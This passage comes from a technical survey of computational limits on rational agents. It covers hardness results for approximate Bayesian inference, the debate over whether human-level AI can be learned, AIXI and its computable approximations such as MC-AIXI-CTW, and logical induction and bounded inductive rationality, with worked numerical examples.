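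Approximation becomes feasible under different restrictions. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that an algorithm based on weighted samples is fast on networks without extreme probabilities. The relevant measure is the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability that a variable's value can have as its parents change. In the medical network, the symptom has a probability of 0.9 in some cases and 0.0001 in others, a ratio of 9,000. If healthy people had the symptom 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9. In a network that encodes a puzzle, each clause is true with probability 1 or 0, depending on its parents, so the ratio is infinite.

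Kwisthout adds that the number of observed variables must be small as well. Each observation can multiply the spread of the sample weights by the ratio. With a ratio of 9, three observations can make the weights differ by a factor of 729, and thirty can make them differ by a factor of 4 × 10^28. If the number of observations is unlimited, even achieving an additive guarantee is NP-hard for any ratio above 1. Many weak observations together can be as decisive as one certain observation, and an agent with rich senses receives many at once.

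It can also be hard to tell whether a problem satisfies a restriction. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) presents a sampling method whose running time depends on how strongly the variables influence one another given the evidence. Kwisthout points out that determining the strength of this influence normally requires the posteriors that the method is supposed to estimate.

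### The argument that approximation is no cure

Kwisthout and colleagues use these results against a common defence of Bayesian models of the mind. Their argument has six steps:

1. Many Bayesian models of the mind require computations that are NP-hard.
2. A mind with limited resources cannot perform such computations in a realistic time on every possible input.
3. If the inputs are unrestricted, approximating the computations is generally NP-hard too.
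4. The assumption that the mind approximates therefore doesn't make these models tractable.
5. Approximation algorithms nevertheless often run fast and perform well, but they do so only on the inputs for which the problem is tractable.
6. Modellers should therefore identify a restriction, such as low treewidth, that makes the problem tractable and that the mind's actual problems plausibly satisfy.

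The first four steps are convincing for conditional probabilities and best explanations. But the letter goes too far when it attributes tractability to the restriction rather than to the loss of exactness. Sampling can estimate an unconditional probability without any restriction on the network. Kwisthout's own later survey adds that in networks without extreme probabilities, exact inference is still intractable but approximation is feasible if there are few findings, so tractability there requires both the restriction and the approximation.

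Many engineers would also reject the demand in step 6. Dechter and Rish (2003) accept that approximation within given error bounds is NP-hard, but observe that some strategies work well in practice, and mention anytime algorithms as one approach. If the worst cases are rare, a designer can test a method on realistic problems without knowing why these are easy. Kwisthout and colleagues could answer that cases are rare only relative to some range of problems, so the engineer is relying on an unstated restriction. This matters most when someone else chooses the problems, because an opponent can select hard cases, which are then no longer rare. Liu suggests that a sender could deliberately make information hard for a receiver to extract, as encryption already does.

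Designers of learning systems argue instead that a system might learn from data to exploit the structure that makes real-world problems manageable, even if nobody can describe that structure.

### Is human-level intelligence too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that this won't produce a human-like mind. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia draws pairs from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person did in it. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given length, such that

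P[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction is the probability of picking a human-like behaviour by chance. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/n^d for some fixed d. The method may fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success also shrinks no faster than this. For example, if 2 out of 10 behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and d is 2, the program only has to be right 20.01% of the time.

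The proof relies on an earlier problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a source of random examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to decide which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could run it with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. They would conclude that the labels are predictable if any of several attempts produced a program that beat chance, and otherwise that they are not. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such method can exist if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

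van Rooij and colleagues add that real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and so face a problem at least as hard. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns well from human behaviour may fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it can't be used to solve that problem. If the task is instead to learn from every distribution that can be sampled in polynomial time, the proof can work, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every simple rule from examples, which computer scientists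 have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would also show that this trivial task is intractable. The mistake is like calling a logical puzzle hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the puzzle might have only two variables in each clause and be easy. The claim about real engineers fails for the same reason, because they need to learn from only one distribution, while Dr. Ingenia has better data but must be able to learn from every distribution.

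A defender of the proof could try to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable. For instance, people can follow algorithms, and nobody can learn to predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret one-time key. Guerzhoy considers this an unnatural learning problem if the data leave out the key, and notes that including people's intermediate steps might make other such tasks easier to learn. A repaired proof would also need to define human behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. For example, convolutional neural networks seem to learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images.

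The objection defeats the proof but does not establish the opposite conclusion, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. Language models predict human text far better than chance, which is some evidence that human behaviour is more learnable than the worst case. But a theorem about what happens as problem size grows is compatible with success at any particular size, so this evidence cannot show how far such learning will scale.

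Small generalizations can also remove the structure that makes a problem tractable. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, and whose hypotheses only partly describe its environment. They give a polynomial-time learner for the case where the hypotheses are sets of linear equations and the options and outcomes each fill a ball. Its total shortfall over T rounds, relative to a strategy that knows the true hypothesis, grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also show that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard.

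## AIXI and its computable approximations

Kosoy and Pathak's learner is fast because its hypotheses have a narrow form. AIXI assumes almost nothing about the environment except that some program could generate it. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No machine can run it, so Hutter and others have developed computable versions that consider fewer programs, run them for less time or plan less thoroughly. Each version gives up some of AIXI's guarantees.

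### Predicting with every program

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method uses a universal computer, which can run any program, and writes each program as a string of bits. A program of length ℓ gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The predictor discards every program that contradicts the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If only two programs remain, of 20 and 23 bits, the shorter has eight times the weight. If they disagree about the next bit, the shorter one's prediction gets a probability of 8/9.

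The method learns quickly when the environment has a short description. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment's true probabilities. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) adapts a proof by Hutter that the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most K × ln 2, however long the predictor runs. If K is 1,000, the limit is 693, so on average a predicted probability is wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 69,300 steps.

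### The decision rule

At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. To choose an action, it considers every possible course of events over the next m steps. The weight of a possible future is

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum is over every program q that reproduces the history so far and then outputs the percepts x₁ to xₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. AIXI's next action is

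argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r₁ + … + rₘ) × w

The argmax is over the first action, each later max is over the action at that step, and each Σ is over the percepts that might follow. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that at every later step it will choose the best action given what it has seen by then.

For example, suppose two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under both programs, lever B always gives a reward of 2. Lever A always gives 0 under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one. With one step left, A has an expected reward of 1, so AIXI pulls B. With two steps left, trying A and then using the better lever has an expected total reward of 3.6, while pulling B twice gives 4, so AIXI still pulls B. With three steps left, the expected total is 6.2 for trying A first and 6 for pulling B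 first, so AIXI tries A. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because it explores whenever the expected gain in later reward exceeds the reward it gives up now.

### How strong the guarantees are

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, partly because it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A second property, self-optimization, applies to classes of environments where a single agent can eventually reach the best possible average reward in all of them. A Bayesian agent that averages over such a class will do so too.

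No agent can do well in every computable environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0 forever. Another environment is identical except that the doors are swapped. No agent can do well in both, because it can't tell which environment it is in before choosing and can't undo a wrong choice. The bound on prediction errors doesn't help, since it covers only the results of actions the agent takes.

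In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. They also showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on the universal computer that defines program length. With a badly chosen computer, a very short program might describe a world that punishes the agent forever for departing from some fixed routine. As long as the routine earned a little reward, AIXI would keep to it and never discover that the punishment did not exist.

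### Uncomputable predictions and exponential plans

The sum over programs is the uncomputable part of the rule, because calculating it requires determining which programs eventually output the observed history, a form of the halting problem. A machine could run more programs for longer, and its estimate of the sum would rise towards the true value, but it could never compute how close the estimate was.

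Planning over a fixed number of steps is computable, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a version of Pac-Man that Veness and colleagues used as a test, the agent has 4 actions, and each percept takes 24 bits. One step allows up to 2^26 combinations of action and percept, and four steps allow up to 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31. A practical version of AIXI has to approximate both the predictions and the planning.

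### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. These programs are candidate policies rather than models of the environment. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A bad program could output a huge estimate, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. At each step it runs all of these and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

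According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each action takes time of order t × 2^l. With l = 100, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. If each program runs for a millisecond, one action takes about 4 × 10^19 years, even though 100 bits can hold only about twelve characters of text. With l = 30, an action still takes twelve days. The initial search for proofs adds time of order P² × 2^P, where P is the maximum proof length in bits.

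AIXItl is optimal in a limited sense. It considers only programs within set length and time limits that have a short enough proof that they never overestimate their expected reward, and its own estimate is at least as high as any of theirs. This excludes excellent programs that lack such a proof. The comparison also uses provable estimates averaged over AIXI's weighted environments, so AIXItl may earn less than a rival in a particular environment. Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic standard allows a program a machine k times faster than its rivals', but for AIXItl k is about 2^l, where l is the limit on program length.

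### Charging programs for running time

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, runs all programs in parallel without needing a time limit for each. It gives a program of ℓ bits a share of the total time proportional to 2^−ℓ. If that program solves the problem in T steps, the search finds the solution after about T × 2^ℓ steps. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps requires about a billion steps of search, or one second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. A 40-bit program with the same running time requires about 13 days.

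Levin search is slower than any given solution program by a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But it works only if the machine can check a proposed solution, as it can for a logical puzzle. An agent usually has no quick way to check that an action is the best one, so Levin search has no guarantees about reward like AIXI's.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior similarly penalizes computation time in prediction. *The New AI* explains that it assumes a total prior probability of at most order 1/t for all data that no method can compute within time t. A later variant, S_Kt, gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ / T, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and T is the time it takes to output the data. Suppose a 10-bit program takes 2^30 steps and a 30-bit program takes 2^5. Under Solomonoff's weighting, the first program has about a million times the weight of the second. Under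 S_Kt, their weights are 2^−40 and 2^−35, so the second has 32 times the weight of the first.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) proves that the loss bound for S_Kt is only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's if a polynomial-time program can compute the true probabilities. The guarantee therefore no longer covers every computable environment. The method is still impractical because computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Schmidhuber's original prior takes only exponential time, but according to the paper, no comparable bound was known for it, except for data drawn from a similar prior. Both results concern prediction, so an agent using either prior would still have to plan.

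### Context trees and simulated futures

Veness and colleagues treated AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour and looked for a practical algorithm that resembled it. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a set of context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. It reads backwards until it reaches a leaf, which stores how often 0 and 1 have followed that context. After z zeros and n ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

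(n + ½) / (z + n + 1)

After one zero and three ones, this is 70%.

There are 458,330 possible trees that look back at most five bits, and more than 2^(2^95) that look back at most 96, the limit in several of the experiments. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly. At each node, it gives half the weight to ending the tree there and half to reading another bit:

P(node) = ½ × P(end here) + ½ × P(branch 0) × P(branch 1)

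Here each P is the probability of the data that have reached that node. Repeating this from the leaves to the root gives larger trees smaller prior weights, much as 2^−ℓ penalizes longer programs. Each new bit affects only one path from root to leaf, so with a depth limit of 96 the agent updates 97 nodes. It keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of the percept.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures instead of examining them all. Each simulation picks actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that the search has rarely tried, and draws percepts from the context trees. When a simulation reaches a new part of the search tree, it continues with random actions to the planning horizon. The search then updates the average reward for each action along the path. The search is an anytime algorithm, and its estimates converge to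 the values that full planning would give with the same model.

### The MC-AIXI-CTW experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games with known optimal solutions and on the much larger Pac-Man. It received no rules and had to learn each game from its percepts. After a training period with many random actions, it played 5,000 steps with no random actions. The table shows the experience and simulations it needed to come close to the optimum. The last column shows its score when the tree search was replaced by a simpler planner that tried each first action many times but chose all later actions at random.

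| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
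| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best response is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This averages 0.25 per round, which matches the agent's score. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent faced an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy, against which the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent reached this level, but only after five million steps.

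The simpler planner did almost as well in most games, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their modest choice of tests, where learning the rules mattered more than planning. The exception was the extended tiger game, in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent can listen for the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner averaged −0.97, about what it would score by listening at every step, since each listen carries a penalty of 1.

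MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight small games, although slow updates limited U-Tree's training. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version of the agent that used a single set of trees for all the bits. This version needed up to a million steps to play rock-paper-scissors optimally, while Active-LZ had still not done so after 100 million.

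Pac-Man had about 10^60 possible states, and the agent could see only nearby walls and limited signs of food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. The agent improved with experience and search, but nobody knew the optimal score, so the experiment could not show how far it was from the best possible play.

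### What the context-tree agent loses

Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW gives simpler models more weight and computes the Bayesian average exactly, but its models are limited to context trees. If the environment's probabilities depend on a limited number of recent steps and never change, the average squared error of the agent's predictions falls towards zero. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent is self-optimizing in environments of this kind that allow recovery from every mistake. They acknowledge that the argument isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem they use covers a countable set of models and theirs is uncountable. The argument also assumes that the agent runs enough simulations to plan accurately.

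The agent loses AIXI's generality. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so Solomonoff induction would learn to predict them, but a context tree that uses only the last 96 bits would predict them no better than coin tosses. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, which would require very large trees and a prohibitive amount of experience.

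MC-AIXI-CTW also loses AIXI's automatic exploration. In the example with two levers, AIXI explores because it can look far enough ahead to see the benefit. In Pac-Man, MC-AIXI-CTW looked only four steps ahead, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random 99.99% of the time at first. After 100,000 steps, it still did so 37% of the time.

### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used amortized inference to approximate Solomonoff induction over a much broader range of patterns than context trees can express. They trained several types of neural network, including transformers, to predict the output of randomly generated programs, each run for a fixed time. Solomonoff's weights cannot be computed, but these outputs are samples from a time-limited version of his distribution. Larger networks generally predicted better, and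 some of what they learned transferred to sequences from other sources.

As with other amortized methods, the network would match the time-limited distribution exactly only if it were large enough and ideally trained, and rare cases, which here are long programs, hardly ever appear in the training data. A real network therefore has no bound like K × ln 2 on its errors in a particular environment. It also only makes predictions, so an agent built on it would need a planner.

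### When the environment contains the agent

In AIXI's theory, the environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns percepts, and the agent's own computation happens outside that program. A real agent runs on hardware that its actions can damage or alter, and it may meet other agents like itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a problem that arises when two AIXI agents interact. Each agent is part of the other's environment, but AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI is uncomputable and falls outside even this class, which is slightly broader than the class of computable environments. Neither agent's hypotheses therefore include the true environment, and the guarantees that depend on its inclusion no longer apply.

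The same difficulty affects some of the computable versions. The bound for S_Kt covers data from sources computable in polynomial time, but computing S_Kt itself takes more than polynomial time, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold when the data come from another agent that uses S_Kt. A context tree limited to the last 96 bits also can't generally represent another MC-AIXI-CTW agent, because that agent's choices depend on its whole history.

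A natural fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as if a single program generated both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) focus on this variant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they formalize several failures commonly attributed to AIXI as a model of an agent inside its environment and try to prove that they occur. This change alone is therefore unlikely to be enough.

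### Reusing earlier computation

AIXI also leaves out the computation needed for its predictions and plans. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that an environment with a short description may still take a lot of computation to predict. An agent with limited computation can do some of this work once and reuse the stored result. AIXI has no computational limit, so a stored result never improves its choices.

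One of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. Simulating 1,024 steps to find one cell's value takes 524,800 updates. But after that many steps, the cell is 1 exactly when its original value differed from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, so a short program can instead scan along the row and compare those two values. Solomonoff's weighting depends on the lengths of the two programs but not on how much computation each one needs.

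Sunehag defines the least work w(r) as the smallest amount of computation with which a system in stored state r can reach a given standard on a task, with a fixed limit on outside help. If r⁺ includes a stored item and r⁻ lacks it but is otherwise the same, the item saves

w(r⁻) − w(r⁺)

The work of producing a stored result is separate from the work saved by using it. Suppose a chess program spends 10^12 steps building a table of endgame results, and each use saves 10^8 steps. Ignoring storage, the program must use the table 10,000 times to recover the steps spent building it, so a program that will play only a few games shouldn't build one.

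The approximations differ in how much earlier computation they reuse. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs again for every action, so the computation per action doesn't fall with experience. Basic Levin search starts afresh on each problem, though Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver reuses programs that solved earlier problems. MC-AIXI-CTW stores its counts in the context trees, and it can keep the relevant part of its search tree from one action to the next. A trained network stores the results of training in its weights.

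Sunehag also describes a way to search for useful routines. The system tries every routine up to a fixed length on a set of training tasks, alternating each one with an exhaustive search that is certain to finish, and keeps the routine with the lowest total work. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the maximum length, as in AIXItl, but the system runs this search over routines only once. The chosen routine can't increase the total work on the training tasks, because using no routine is one of the options. It may still be useless on later tasks, so an agent deciding whether to run the search has to estimate which problems it will meet.

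## Reasoning about mathematics without time for a proof

AIXI can be uncertain about which program generates its observations, but it always knows what a given program will output. A real machine often doesn't, because it has no time to run the program. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that follows from what a reasoner knows but that the reasoner has not yet worked out.

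The definition of π fixes its 10^100th decimal digit, but every known method of finding that digit would take far more steps than any computer could carry out. A ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 seems worth about 10 cents, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this price. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. The probability of a 7 must then also be 1. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that the theory can describe uncertainty about a coin toss, which no amount of thinking will resolve, but not uncertainty that more thinking would remove. The theory assumes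 that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

An obvious fix is to apply the law only to implications the reasoner has already proved. This allows a price of 10 cents, but also 90 cents. A useful theory must explain why 10 cents is better.

### Belief with limited effort

Logicians who study knowledge face the same problem. In the standard approach, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) instead uses numbered levels of belief, where level k contains the sentences the agent can confirm with at most k units of effort.

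At level 0, the agent can read a conclusion off a stored statement, use a known fact to rule out alternatives, and combine separate beliefs with "and" or "or". At level 1, it can also suppose that a variable is true, then suppose that it is false, and accept a conclusion that follows at level 0 in both cases. Each further level allows one more nested supposition.

For example, suppose an agent has stored two statements:

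1. It is raining or the sprinkler is on.
2. Either it is not raining and the sprinkler is off, or the grass is wet.

Neither statement establishes a single fact that rules out part of the other, so "the grass is wet" is not at level 0. At level 1, the agent first supposes that it is raining. This rules out the first half of statement 2, so the grass is wet. The agent then supposes that it is not raining. By statement 1, the sprinkler must be on, which again rules out the first half of statement 2. The grass is wet in both cases, so the conclusion belongs to level 1.

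Most people would find this conclusion obvious, so the number of suppositions may be a poor measure of human effort. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their logic still needs to be compared with human performance.

If the level k is fixed and each stored fact is a list of alternatives, the agent can check whether a sentence belongs to level k in polynomial time. With 100 variables, a program that tries every choice of supposition considers 200 cases at level 1, 40,000 at level 2, and about 10^23 at level 10. An agent with finite knowledge can reach every consequence of its beliefs at some level, though it may need as many levels as there are variables. The logic doesn't determine which level to use, so the designer needs a separate rule for choosing one.

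Contradictory beliefs become a problem at higher levels. The five-clause puzzle from the discussion of exact reasoning has no solution, but an agent that has stored all five clauses detects no contradiction at level 0. At level 1, supposing a true and supposing a false both lead to a contradiction, so the agent counts every sentence as believed.

This approach also doesn't help with the bet on π. The agent would answer "no" for each of the ten possible digits, meaning only that it had failed to confirm any of them. It needs degrees of belief to set a price for the bet.

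### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revise them daily. They treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. They aim for the prices to become accurate well before the proofs arrive.

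"Logical Induction" defines good prices using hypothetical traders that can buy or sell any share at the listed price. A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, based on the prices so far. The number of steps it takes to work out its strategy for day n must be at most polynomial in n.

Suppose the market sells shares in "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to 9 for 8 cents each. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents, and the set is certain to be worth $1. If the shares cost 12 cents each, the trader can make 20 cents by selling a set. The trader doesn't need to know the digit to profit from prices that don't add up to $1.

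A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses on a given day by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the statement is proved on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9 and could lose all of it, because the theorems proved so far don't rule out that the statement is false. From day 10, every share is certain to be worth $1, and after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its gains keep growing and it could never have lost more than $4.50.

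A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A classical argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The criterion weakens this argument by requiring a reasoner to be safe only from betting strategies that an efficient program can find.

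### Building the market

Prices depend on what the traders do, and the traders respond to prices, so it isn't obvious that suitable prices exist. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would stop it from trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every order to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

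They build the market in four steps:

1. The program lists all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program at its limit.
2. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could push the trader's losses above b.
3. It combines the traders into one firm, in which trader number k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). On day n, the firm includes only the first n traders.
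4. It searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars from that day's orders, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

For example, suppose the firm orders 5 × (0.1 − p) shares in "the digit is 7" when the price is p dollars. At 10 cents it orders nothing, so it can't profit. If the firm would still buy at $1, the program can set the price at $1, where a buyer can't profit. If it would still sell at zero, the program can set the price at zero, where a seller can't profit. A fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once.

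Over all the days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it always holds a fixed fraction of that trader's orders (with a large enough budget) and can lose at most $2 on all the others. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion. Three of them show how it handles the problem of logical omniscience.

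The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 40 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability, so every theorem has a final price of $1. The reasoner therefore becomes logically omniscient in the limit without having to start that way.

If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. Confirming it for input n might mean running the program for 2^n days, but the inductor's day-n price for the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2 still approaches $1. The price can't keep falling to 95 cents, because a trader could then buy a share each time and make 5 cents when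 the proof arrived.

The positions in a sequence of digits of π can grow so fast that the market never has time to compute the digits. If no method with the market's computing time can predict these digits better than chance, the price of "the digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The criterion therefore implies the intuitive answer to the original bet without assuming it.

### Three weaknesses of logical induction

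All these guarantees describe what happens eventually. A trader can gain only a limited amount in a finite number of days, so the criterion allows bad prices for any finite period. A logical inductor could price "the 10^100th digit is a 9" at 99 cents on each of its first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful bound on how long it takes to reach good prices, so their theory doesn't determine what to pay for the ticket today.

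The construction is also too slow to be practical. To test one list of prices, the program considers every combination of truth values for the sentences that the firm is trading. With 100 sentences, there are 2^100 combinations, and the program may have to test an enormous number of lists. The market doesn't require logical omniscience, but no machine could keep up with its computations for long. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no effective estimates of the computation it would need for particular tasks, so a designer can't use the theory to decide how much hardware a problem requires.

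Finally, a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. It doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought.

### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the option's reward from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward.

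A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence for rejecting it. To get this evidence, the agent sometimes follows the hypothesis's recommendation and keeps a record:

record = Σ (reward received − reward promised)

The sum is over these tests. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the record falls without limit.

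Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payment and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, which is 1 or 0. The guaranteed payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and promises that amount. Its record stays at zero, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the payment. A second hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises and the agent can't keep rejecting it. A third also recommends the bet but promises 0.9. It falls short by an average of 0.4, so its record is about −40 after 100 tests, and the agent can reject it.

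If similar hypotheses promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, the agent's estimates must approach at least 0.6 when the payment is 0.6 and at least 0.5 when it is 0.3. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn that much, an average of 0.55. It can do so only by taking the payment when it is 0.6 and betting on the digit when it is 0.3. Always taking the payment would earn an average of 0.45, and always betting would earn 0.5.

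The theory also handles a decision in which a logically omniscient agent, one that knows all logical facts, can never choose the better option. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this decision, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose. If it were going to choose A, B would be worth more, and if it were going to choose B, A would be worth more. An agent that learns from rewards finds that B gives 0 whenever it chooses B, while A always gives 0.5, so it settles on A.

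Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computation can meet their conditions. This partly answers the complaint that logical induction offers no account of action. Their agent considers the reward from the current decision but not its effect on later ones, so the theory doesn't cover planning. Its guarantees also hold only in the limit, so an agent that satisfies them may still bet badly on its first thousand digits. They argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, for instance, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty by fixing the machine and the range of problems in advance.

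### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often make good estimates long before they have a proof, and without learning from a long series of similar questions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn one method mathematicians use into a general theory. If a reasoner can estimate the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how they are related, it multiplies the two to estimate the probability of both. It revises this estimate if someone later points out a connection.

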